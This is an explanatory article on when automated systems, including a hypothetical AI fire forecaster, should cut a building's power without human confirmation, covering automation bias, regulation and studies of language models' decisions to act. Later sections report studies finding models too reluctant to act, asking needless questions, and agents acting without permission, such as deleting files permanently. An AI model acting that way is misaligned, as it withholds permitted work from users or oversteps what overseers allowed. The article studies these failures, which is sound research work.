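Requiring two of three sensors to agree is common because it reduces both missed shutdowns and unnecessary ones, known as spurious trips, compared with relying on one sensor. With only two sensors, whether one or both must detect danger depends on which error does more harm. Spurious trips can be dangerous because restarting a plant may involve unusual temperatures and pressures. IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, grades shutdown functions by how often they fail to act when needed. Designers must set a separate limit for spurious trips.

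Sensors often fail together, for example because one technician set them all incorrectly. If each sensor misses 2% of real dangers and a shared fault causes a tenth of those misses, two-out-of-three voting will still miss at least 0.2% of real dangers. Similarly, if a system polled three fire-prediction models that had all learned from the same records or used readings from the same faulty thermometer, their agreement would add little evidence.

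### Acting on a forecast of shaking

Earthquake early warning is closer to a pre-emptive power cut, because it triggers a response before the harm arrives. Sensors near where an earthquake starts detect the first waves, and software estimates how strongly the ground will shake farther away. San Francisco's BART railway automatically slows its trains when it receives such a warning. The earthquake has already begun by then, so the software only has to forecast how severe it will be in each place.

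The strength of shaking is still hard to predict. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) found in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that it varies so much, even with the right magnitude and location, that correct alerts should not be the most common outcome. Users who ask for an alert only when the software predicts damaging shaking will sometimes get a false alarm, but more often they will experience damaging shaking without an alert.

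Minson and colleagues therefore recommend that users who can tolerate false alarms choose alerts for shaking far too weak to cause damage. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* reports an example in which a place with two damaging earthquakes per decade would get about four false warnings per decade to have an excellent chance of being warned of both earthquakes.

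Whether four false alarms are worth it depends on how much the precaution costs compared with the damage it prevents. Let r be the damage from an unexpected earthquake divided by the cost of the precaution, and suppose the precaution prevents all of that damage. A sensitive system that acts six times and prevents two losses saves (2r − 6) times the cost of one precaution. A stricter system that catches one earthquake, misses the other and gives no false alarms saves (r − 1) times that cost. The sensitive system is better if r is above 5. If slowing a train costs $1,000 and a derailment would cost $50,000, r is 50, and the sensitive system saves $94,000 compared with $49,000 for the stricter one.

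If r is below 3, the sensitive system does more harm than having no warnings. For most actions people take after an earthquake warning, r is far above 3, because actions like ducking under a table do almost no harm. Cutting power to the building with five dependent people is much closer to the limit, because a fire there does only 5.4 times as much harm as a cut.

Low thresholds also give people more time. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, and waiting to see whether one grows uses up warning time. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulates the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and finds that alerts set for weak or light shaking could have given up to 20 or 30 seconds of warning in places that later shook strongly. The simulation doesn't show how many people would have received the alerts or acted on them.

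False alarms may damage trust less if people can feel that something happened. Saunders, Minson and Baltay (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, look for thresholds that limit most precautionary earthquake alerts to places where people are likely to feel some shaking. People usually get no such sign when power is cut pre-emptively.

In Japan, seismic circuit breakers switch off a home's electricity after strong shaking, to prevent fires from damaged wiring and overturned heaters. Many models built into a fuse box first sound an alarm and wait about three minutes, so people can move around with the lights on. The government advises households that depend on medical equipment to have a backup battery. These breakers cut the power before any fire starts, with no information about who is home, but strong shaking is much clearer evidence of danger than a statistical forecast on an ordinary day.

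### What an AI forecaster would share with these systems

| System | What it acts on | Time available | Who keeps power or avoids the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip relay | A fault on the line | A fraction of a second | Nobody on that section |
| Load shedding | Falling frequency | About a second | Circuits chosen beforehand |
| Industrial shutdown | Readings past a limit | Often seconds | Equipment with a separate supply |
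| Earthquake warning | Forecast shaking | Seconds | Users who choose a higher threshold |
| System in the invented building | Forecast fire | Up to an hour | Depends on the data and wiring |

The best reason to leave people out of the decision is speed, since nobody can approve a cut in a tenth of a second. That reason mostly doesn't apply to the building's system, because a caretaker can often answer a telephone within a few minutes. It would apply only if the forecast risk rose so sharply that a fire was likely within moments.

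A fixed and tested rule is also harder to achieve with an AI system than with a relay. Technicians can repeatedly feed a relay an artificial fault current and check that it opens on time. They can use similar tests to check that an AI system sends the right signal when it estimates a 10% risk, but not that the estimate is well calibrated. If the developer retrains the model, some of the past evidence of its calibration no longer applies.

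It is more realistic to limit what the system can switch off. A system that can switch off only one suspect circuit can do much less harm than one that controls the main switch. Its owners can also put medical equipment on a protected circuit, which works even if no one has registered as dependent on electricity. Fast-trip relays have no such exemptions, so their widespread use does not show that automatic cuts are safe for people who depend on electricity.

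The fast-trip programme suggests a better use for an uncertain forecast. At a 10% risk of fire, the system in the building could make the circuit breakers more sensitive for the next hour instead of cutting the power. If the breakers then prevented 65% of fires by cutting the power at the first sign of a fault, and tripped needlessly in 5% of the hours when no fire was coming, they would cut the power in 11% of all hours with a 10% risk. The table gives the expected losses in equivalent fatalities.

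| Choice at 10% risk | Empty | 100 people, 1 dependent | 100 people, 5 dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.0050 | 0.0550 | 0.0550 |
| Cut at once | 0.0015 | 0.0265 | 0.1065 |
| Make the breakers more sensitive | 0.0019 | 0.0216 | 0.0304 |

Weighted by the owners' probabilities for the three occupancies, the average loss is 0.017 with sensitive breakers, 0.035 with an immediate cut and 0.040 with holding. The sensitive breakers do well because they disconnect people far less often, and usually when there is direct evidence of a fault.

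The 65% is an assumption based on PG&E's overhead lines. Indoor wiring can overheat at a loose connection without producing a current that a breaker would detect as a fault. With one dependent person, an immediate cut would be better if the breakers prevented fewer than about 56% of fires. With five dependent people, the breakers would need to prevent only about 10% of fires to be better than holding, so even a fairly poor fault detector could be useful in the building where a mistaken cut does the most harm.

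## When should a person have to confirm the cut?

The system in the invented building has up to an hour, and a caretaker may know who depends on the power. Requiring confirmation gives the system a chance to find out, but a fire could start before the answer comes. Confirmation is therefore worth requiring only if the benefit of the answer to the decision is likely to outweigh the harm from the delay.

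### How long an answer is worth waiting for

Suppose the caretaker always knows the occupancy, the 10% risk is spread evenly over the hour, and the danger ends after that hour. If the caretaker answers after t hours, a cut can reduce only the remaining share of the risk, 1 − t. The table gives the benefit of waiting and then making the better choice, compared with leaving the power on.

| Answer after t hours | Owners' probability | Best choice | Net benefit |
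|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 30% | Cut | 0.0045 × (1 − t) − 0.001 |
| 100 people, 1 dependent | 50% | Cut | 0.0495 × (1 − t) − 0.021 |
| 100 people, 5 dependent | 20% | Hold | 0 |

Weighting the three rows by their probabilities gives

0.0261 × (1 − t) − 0.0108

With an instant answer this is 0.0153 equivalent fatalities, while cutting at once without asking is worth 0.0050. Waiting is better as long as

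0.0261 × (1 − t) − 0.0108 > 0.0050

which holds until t is about 0.39 hours, or 24 minutes. Each minute of waiting costs about 0.0004, and after 24 minutes the delay has used up the 0.0103 that the answer was worth. This leaves out the few cases in which a fire breaks out during the wait and makes the cut pointless. Counting them would extend the limit by about a minute.

The limit depends on the risk. At 12% it falls to 16 minutes, because each minute of delay adds more expected harm and avoiding a cut when five people depend on the power has less benefit. Above 20.4% the system should cut in all three cases, so there is no reason to ask. Below 8.6% the system would leave the power on without an answer, so waiting for one does not add to the fire risk. Below 2.2% no answer could justify a cut, so there is no reason to call the caretaker.

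Caretakers also make mistakes. Suppose the system asks a caretaker whether five people depend on the power, and the caretaker is equally likely to answer correctly whether or not they do.

| Chance that the answer is right | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes |
| 80% | 14 minutes |
| 70% | 7 minutes |
| 60% | Less than a minute |

A caretaker is more likely to overlook dependent people than to report some who aren't there. If the caretaker missed all five half the time and never raised a false alarm, the limit on waiting would be about 10 minutes. It can therefore be worth waiting longer for a better-informed person than for one who answers faster.

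### What silence should mean

If nobody answers, the system eventually has to act on what it knew at the start. A cut after t hours without an answer has an average net benefit of

0.036 × (1 − t) − 0.031

This falls to zero after about 8 minutes, when the remaining risk drops below the 8.6% threshold for unknown occupancy. If the danger ends with the hour, a system that cuts by default after 15 minutes without a reply will on average do more harm than one that leaves the power on.

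Other dangers persist. A loose connection that stays under load may carry the same 10% risk over each following hour. A cut is then still worth 0.0050 over the next hour, whether the system has waited 8 minutes or 80 for a reply, and the wait has only exposed the building to more risk.

Each hazard therefore needs its own default, set in advance. If a cable is overloaded only until a machine finishes its run, the system should stop considering a blind cut after 8 minutes. If a joint is corroding, the system should cut power when no one responds. When the system can't tell which kind of hazard it faces, a blind cut after half an hour is worthwhile only if the chance that the risk is renewing is above about 72%.

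Whether to wait depends on how likely an answer is. If the danger ends with the hour, waiting five minutes has a benefit of 0.0131 if an answer arrives at the end of that time, but 0.0020 if nobody answers and the system cuts the power without knowing who is affected. Waiting is better than cutting immediately if the chance of an answer within the five minutes is above about 27%. A caretaker on duty at noon is probably likely enough to answer, but one asleep at three in the morning may not be.

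Silence can also be evidence about who is inside, but whether it supports a cut depends on why people do not answer. Suppose the system rings every flat, and that when people are inside, somebody answers nine times in ten. Silence then raises the chance that the building is empty from 30% to 81%, and lowers the threshold for a cut from 8.6% to 7.0%. But if nobody answers half the time when five dependent people are inside, perhaps because several are bedridden, then after silence the chance that five dependent people are inside is 22%, slightly more than before the calls, and the system should hold.

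### When approval adds only delay

A person who sees only the system's own estimate can add little to the decision. If the screen shows "10% risk, recommend cut", the caretaker can accept or distrust the number but learns nothing about the people who would lose power. Confirmation also adds little when the person has only seconds to answer, because nobody can check a register or knock on a door in that time.

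Even a well-informed caretaker may come to approve every recommendation out of habit. Confirmation then produces the same cuts as a system acting alone, but later. A five-minute delay removes 0.0030 of the 0.0050 benefit.

Experiments suggest that automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it, is a serious risk. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulator for *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a monitoring aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

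Trained pilots made a similar mistake in a flight simulator in *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The simulator falsely warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who got the warning shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there. The decision closely resembles the one in the building because in both cases a fire warning prompts someone to switch off something people depend on.

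In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, and the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
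| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The radiologists had the image and time to study it, so having independent evidence was not enough to prevent these errors.

None of the experiments involved a power cut, and a caretaker who knows a ventilator user may be harder to mislead than a student watching gauges. As a rough illustration, suppose the caretaker approved 65% of the cuts that would affect five dependent people and all of the justified ones. The longest wait worth accepting would then fall from 24 minutes to about 7.

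A second approver may not catch the system's mistakes. In a later simulator study, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no less likely to miss problems that the aid didn't flag.

How the options are displayed may matter more. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions, a tool that gives grid operators in a control room evidence for and against several options. Operators choose among these instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation. In the building, the caretaker could see "cut everything", "cut one circuit" and "leave on", each with a note that occupancy data is missing. A question such as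 "Does anyone inside use a breathing machine?" would let the caretaker add knowledge that the system lacks.

Owners can also check whether the person confirming cuts is judging each one or approving them out of habit. With their probabilities, a well-informed caretaker should refuse about one cut in five at a 10% risk. Such a caretaker would approve 20 in a row only about 1% of the time, so a run like that is a reason to suspect habit. A person can also reject alarms out of habit. In the earlier example with 1,000 false alarms and 9 true ones a year, a manager who rejected every alarm would be right 99% of the time but would prevent none of the fires.

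### Confidence bands

Some designers use the system's confidence to decide when it should ask a person for confirmation. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes software that uses language models to diagnose and repair faults at charging stations.

| Confidence in the repair | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Acts and records the action |
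| 0.85 to 0.90 | Acts and notifies an operator |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Recommends, and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Passes the case to a person with the full context |
| Below 0.50 | Requires a human expert |

The confidence score estimates how likely the repair is to work, and Cherifi sets the threshold for acting alone so that failures stay below a target rate. That suits restarting a lost connection, where a failed attempt usually just prolongs the fault. It is the wrong test for cutting the building's power, because a system can give 99% confidence that opening the main switch will cut the power and still have no basis for deciding whether it should. If the score instead measured the chance of fire, the system would always refer a 10% risk to a human expert, even in a building known to be empty, where a 2.2% risk is enough to justify a cut.

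The four-hour limit would also be useless for a danger that lasts one hour, because a request still waiting when the danger ends has the same effect as a decision to hold.

Cherifi bars the software from taking some actions on its own, whatever its confidence score. It may not operate high-voltage direct-current contactors (heavy-duty switches), grid protection relays or emergency stops, and it needs a person's approval to end a charging session or change the power level. These limits protect people even when the confidence score is badly wrong. The same standard would rule out automatically cutting power to a whole building, which can do far more harm than interrupting one car's charging.

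However, the design also lets a small model inside each charger monitor electrical readings and take "immediate protective action". The paper does not explain how this fits with the barred list. It would be reasonable to let a device act alone on a measured fault but require a person to approve a cut based on a forecast.

When the software is allowed to act alone, it first saves the charger's state, and it reverses its steps if a check afterwards fails. It also limits similar actions to three in five minutes. A rate limit would also help in the building, because a faulty sensor could otherwise cut power again each time the caretaker restored it.

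In tests on 18,000 labelled incidents, the software resolved 78% without a person, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. Adjusting its confidence scores to match observed results barely changed the accuracy of its diagnoses, but raised the share of incidents it resolved alone from 42.8% to 78%. The scores therefore determine how often the software acts without a person. The evidence is limited because Cherifi founded the company behind the product, ran all the tests himself and has no field results.

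Confidence scores may also become less reliable over a long task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks. An owner who wants to use confidence bands should therefore test the scores at the moment the system would act, after it has read the sensors, identified the circuit and searched the register.

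### Deferring when a critical fact is missing

Another approach is to ask whenever the system lacks a fact that matters, however confident it is. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built a gate that checks commands before a robot acts on them. A language model lists the possible hazards and the missing facts, and marks which facts are critical. Fixed rules then decide:

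- The gate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
- It defers to a person if a critical fact is unknown, if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, or if the hazard is not in its library.
- Otherwise it authorises the command, with conditions that the robot must meet throughout the task.

When an AI system is missing information, it should ask for it instead of assuming a default value such as zero. Before cutting power to a building, for example, it should ask who depends on that power. Similarly, if it is told to bring "the bottle" from the fridge to someone in a bedroom, it should ask what is in the bottle.

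On a benchmark of 230 tasks, the gate authorised none of the unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. Two earlier systems that checked commands against constraints authorised 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. But the gate deferred on only 28.3% of the ambiguous tasks, where asking was the correct response. Obi and colleagues say it could resolve some of the other ambiguous tasks through its own reasoning, but they acknowledge that its deferrals need more work. The gate's fixed rules can respond only to an unknown that the language model has identified and marked as critical.

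The gate also blocked all 30 scenarios in a simulated home, including 10 with missing information. Every scenario was hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have scored just as well. The benchmark is better evidence because it also measured how many safe tasks the gate allowed.

Deferring to a person is a safe default for a robot that has not yet picked up the bottle, but deferring a power cut leaves the fire risk in place. A system that uses this rule for power cuts therefore needs a deadline for the person's answer and a default action if none comes. It should treat a fact as critical only if the fact could change the decision. Occupancy could change it only when the fire risk is between 2.2% and 20.4%.

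### When one person has many alarms

A duty manager may be responsible for hundreds of buildings, so a question about one delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a fact and can search records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

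An agent that has other useful work to do should often ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In one numerical example, allowing agents to withdraw questions lowered the expected loss from 3.60 to 3.55, although it raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. A system that asks often may therefore be using people's time well. The building's system should call the caretaker and search the medical register at the same time, and cancel the call if the register makes the caretaker's answer unnecessary.

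Wang and colleagues also show that ranking tasks by a score calculated separately for each one can't always identify which question the person should answer first, because adding a third task can reverse the best order of the other two. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other because they need the same person. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules for when to ask.

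These savings may not carry over to fire alarms. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that delay does harm at a steady rate. But a caretaker can be wrong, and a fire can make an answer useless before it arrives. The point about shared attention still holds. Suppose three buildings like the one in the example raise alarms at once, and one manager needs ten minutes to check each. The answers would arrive after 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The third would come after the 24-minute limit, so the system should cut power to one building immediately without asking, unless a second person can take the call.

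### Smaller cuts and warnings

A system that can cut power to just part of a building may have less need for confirmation. Suppose the suspect circuit supplies a fifth of the building, and each person who depends on power has a one in five chance of being on it. Because the system may have picked the wrong circuit, switching it off removes only 70% of the fire risk instead of 90%. The table gives expected losses in equivalent fatalities when the risk of fire is 10%.

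| Choice | Empty | 100 people, 1 dependent | 100 people, 5 dependent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.0050 | 0.0550 | 0.0550 | 0.0400 |
| Cut the whole building | 0.0015 | 0.0265 | 0.1065 | 0.0350 |
| Cut the suspect circuit | 0.0017 | 0.0207 | 0.0367 | 0.0182 |

Cutting one circuit without knowing who is there gives a lower average loss than 0.0247, which is what the system could achieve with only a main switch and an instant, perfect answer about occupancy. Better switches can therefore reduce losses more than better information. Cutting one circuit is better than cutting the whole building as long as it removes at least 28% of the risk. The advantage depends on where the people who rely on power are, since all five could be in the fifth of the building that is cut off.

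Warning people before a cut gives them time to protect themselves. Announcing the cut ten minutes ahead adds 0.006 to fire losses because of the delay, but the warning makes up for this if at least one in five people who depend on power use the time to connect a battery or reach help. It may also prompt others to leave, which lowers the loss if a fire starts. A loudspeaker can reach visitors and people who aren't on any register, although someone who can't move may need help to act on the warning.

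Another option is to cut the power first and ask the caretaker afterwards. If every dependent person has a battery that lasts longer than the caretaker takes to answer, the system can restore the power in time if it learns that five people depend on it. The answer is just as useful, and the building isn't at risk while the system waits. Cutting first would be the worst order for someone whose ventilator has no battery. Restoring the power also restores the fire risk, so someone should stay near the suspect wiring until an electrician has inspected it.

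### What the EU AI Act requires

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. A utility's automatic shutoff system could well fit this description, because it exists to protect people and property. It is less clear that a private monitor on a building's own wiring would count as part of the electricity supply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk.

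Article 14, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires designers to make effective human oversight possible while a high-risk system is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

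The Article requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for electricity, which suggests that the legislators did not intend one. A system that cuts power automatically could therefore comply if people can oversee and stop it, although the Act also requires oversight to match the risks and the system's autonomy.

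A stop button is weak protection against a mistaken cut. If the switch opens in a fraction of a second, nobody can press the button in time, and stopping the software afterwards does not by itself restore the power. A halt that is safe for the controller may still leave a ventilator without power. An announced delay before each cut would make the button much more useful.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. That amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, both give the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products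 already covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* reports that this change, a new Article 6(1a), applies from 2 August 2028. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, so the change may affect devices with built-in AI more than a utility's stand-alone software.

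### US guidance

The main US guidance on AI in equipment that controls physical processes advises owners to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. This goes further on confirmation than Article 14 does, but the guidance is not legally binding. CISA and ASD's ACSC published it on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from five other countries.

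The agencies warn that models of a physical process can drift over time and no longer match the equipment. Rewiring a building, for example, may make an old estimate of fire risk wrong, so the owners should then require approval again until they have tested the system on the new wiring. The agencies also warn that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. A caretaker who routinely approves cuts without checking has in effect bypassed the safety process, even if the log shows a person's name beside every cut.

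## Do language models judge well when to act?

Instead of asking a caretaker, a developer could let a language model, a program that reads and writes text, make the whole decision and operate the switch. The tests described below cover decisions of the same form, though none involves cutting a building's power on a fire forecast. A model must decide whether to act on uncertain evidence, acting wrongly and wrongly holding back do different amounts of harm, and an important fact may be missing.

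### Choices that contradict the model's own estimate

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) turned records from 20 public datasets into 200 short descriptions, on subjects from medicine to equipment failure. One describes a 27-year-old student who has passed no courses and may drop out. The researchers first asked each model how likely the event was. In a new conversation, they gave it the same description, told it how bad each kind of error would be, and asked for a probability and a choice.

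If F is the loss from acting needlessly and M is the loss from not acting when the event happens, the model should act when its probability for the event is at least F / (F + M). For the student, needless support is a loss of 100 and a missed dropout is a loss of 1,000, so the threshold is 9.1%. The same formula works for the building if F is the harm from cutting the power and M is the extra harm from leaving it on when the fire comes. With one dependent person, F is 0.021 and M is 0.474 equivalent fatalities, which again gives a threshold of 4.2%.

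Six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families judged poorly when to act. When they had to answer at once, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Seeing the costs also shifted their probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation. In the building with five dependent people, a shift of that size could raise a 10% estimate above the 20.4% threshold. The model would then cut the power because of how someone described the stakes, even though the wiring had not changed.

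Step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to 5% to 8% of cases for three of the models, but the other three still erred in 15% to 50%. Yamin and colleagues then trained all six on examples in which the correct choice followed from the model's own first estimate. After training, the three better models chose wrongly in fewer than 2% of cases when the stakes were presented in a form used in training. When the form was new, two of those three did worse than with step-by-step prompting alone. A model trained on bets and insurance may therefore misapply the same rule when deciding whether to cut power.

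### When a cost is missing

In a second test, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with irrelevant sentences of the same length. For example, the student's case still gives the cost of a missed dropout, but instead of the cost of needless support it says that the support takes about 45 minutes. The correct answer is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

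| Version of the models | Correct about which costs were missing, if any | Correct overall, including the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering at once | 11% to 43% | 30% at most |
| Untrained, with reasoning or a worked example | 87% at most | About 70% for the larger models |
| Trained, answering at once | 85% to 99.7% | 78% to 94% |
| One trained model to check for missing costs, another to choose | 85% to 99.7% | 88% to 99% for five of the six |

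A model that always reported that nothing was missing would have been right about the costs in 50% of cases. The untrained models scored below 50% when they answered immediately, so they must also have misjudged many of the cases where nothing was missing.

A system that knows how many people are in a building but not how many depend on the power cannot estimate the harm of cutting it needlessly. If it does not know the headcount either, it also cannot estimate the harm of leaving the power on when the danger is real. If the system states which number is missing, the caretaker knows what to find out.

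A model can complete the test by declining to decide, but if it declines in the building, the power stays on and the operator still has to choose whether to cut it. For a power cut, a better answer would also give the action to take by default.

The results concern coherence, which is whether a model's choices follow from its own probabilities. A model could get full marks even if those probabilities were badly wrong. The largest of the six models has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, coherent.

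### Asking when the answer cannot matter

Some missing facts, such as occupancy when the fire risk is above 20.4%, don't change the decision. At a 25% risk, waiting ten minutes would add about 0.02 equivalent fatalities in the full building.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models can tell when a question is unnecessary. In some tasks, a group is choosing an apartment and has left one preference unstated. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the model should choose it. Otherwise, it should ask. In other tasks, no option meets all the requirements, so the model should propose relaxing a requirement.

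OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. Half of the tasks gave it enough information to act, and it failed to act in about 14% of those, which accounted for 303 of its 321 errors. It missed fewer than 1% of the cases that needed a question or a changed requirement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have acted.

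Some of this came from the wording of the request. On another set of tasks, Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs, which rose to 98.3% when the request stated exactly what the answer should contain. The tasks are puzzles with exact solutions, and a needless question only lowers the score.

### Telling cases apart and being ready to act

A model may judge badly when to act because it cannot tell which cases call for action, or because it can tell but acts too readily or too reluctantly. A single accuracy figure can hide this difference. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, separates the two. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells cases that call for action from cases that do not. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before acting.

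Let H be the share of justified cases in which the model acts, and A the share of unjustified cases in which it acts. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(A)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(A))

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A positive criterion means the model is reluctant to act.

Suppose two hypothetical models each face 200 alarms, all with a 10% risk in the full building. In 100 of them, one person depends on the power, so the model should cut it. In the other 100, five people do, so the model should leave it on.

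| | Reluctant model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Justified cuts made | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unjustified cuts made | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Criterion | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| Net benefit, in equivalent fatalities | +0.6 | −0.5 |

Both models are right equally often, but the reluctant one does some good while the eager one does more harm than never cutting power would. Raising the eager model's criterion for cutting power would fix most of this problem. A model with low sensitivity needs better information or training instead.

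Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured both quantities in 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their 1,880 questions pair a physical situation with a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. The researchers used a fixed rule to calculate how much closer to normal the tool would bring the situation, which told them the right answer and how strong the case for it was.

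Larger models in the same family were generally better at telling the cases apart, but size did not determine how readily they acted. Of two Mistral-Small releases, each with 24 billion parameters, one leaned toward acting and the other leaned against it. A building owner who installs a new version of a model could therefore get a system that cuts power much more or less readily, even if its accuracy stays the same.

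The researchers could estimate the criterion reliably for 21 of the models that answered without extended reasoning, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act. Part of this reluctance may be a tendency to answer "no". When they reversed the question so that "no" meant act, most of the reluctance disappeared in 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, but the other 12 were still reluctant.

The models' judgments also depended on whether an action would help, but hardly at all on how much it would help. None of the models reliably approved the most helpful actions more often than slightly helpful ones. That would be a serious weakness when deciding whether to cut power, because the right choice depends on the size of each loss.

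Developers can shift a model's criterion for acting. Dong and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of four models to make them readier to act, then trained each original model to imitate its adjusted copy. Readiness to act rose in all 23 combinations of model and outside test that they scored, with no clear loss in the ability to distinguish when to act from when not to. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had acted too rarely, and mostly fell or stayed level where it had acted too often.

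A model's criterion on the household questions poorly predicted its criterion on other tests, so an owner would have to measure the model's criterion on power-cut cases. The household questions also all follow one short template, and the study includes none of the leading commercial models.

### The costs that a choice implies

Emergency triage resembles the power-cut decision. A needless trip to hospital is like a needless power cut, and a missed emergency is like a fire that starts after the system leaves the power on. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely it was that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do. From many such answers, they estimated how many times worse than a needless visit a missed emergency would have to be to best explain each model's choices. For example,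 a model that refers every patient with more than a one in eleven chance of an emergency treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a needless visit.

The study followed up an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. In that test, the service recommended hospital for only 48% of emergencies, and for about 10% of other cases. The new study ran six models, each at three levels of reasoning, on the same doctor-written cases. Its main comparison used 576 of them, including 64 emergencies.

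The models ranked patients well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time. When GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no more needless referrals. Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from how the service weighted the two errors, rather than from an inability to recognise emergencies. The weighting doesn't explain all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers could not test the service itself, because the version in the earlier study is no longer available.

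When nobody stated how bad each error was, the ratios implied by the models' choices varied widely between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. In the building, a missed fire is 44 times as bad as a needless cut if the building is empty, about 23 times as bad with one dependent person inside, and about 4 times as bad with five. A model with an unstated ratio of 10 to 1 would cut the power at any risk above 9.1%, so at a 10% risk it would do so even with five dependent people inside.

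Stating the ratio helped, but not equally for every model:

- GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely across most of its range when they reasoned first.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction, but by less than the prompt asked.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely moved when they did little or no reasoning.

Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system that hasn't been told how bad each kind of mistake would be should ask, or use a clearly stated default that puts safety first. In triage, that default means sending the patient to hospital. In a decision about cutting power, neither cutting it nor leaving it on is clearly the safe choice.

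### Judging an action and carrying it out

A model may say that an agent should ask before acting, but act without asking when it does the task itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models from five families on 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, purchases and similar work. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a folder. The agent can reasonably move a file to the bin, where the user can recover it, but may need permission to delete it permanently.

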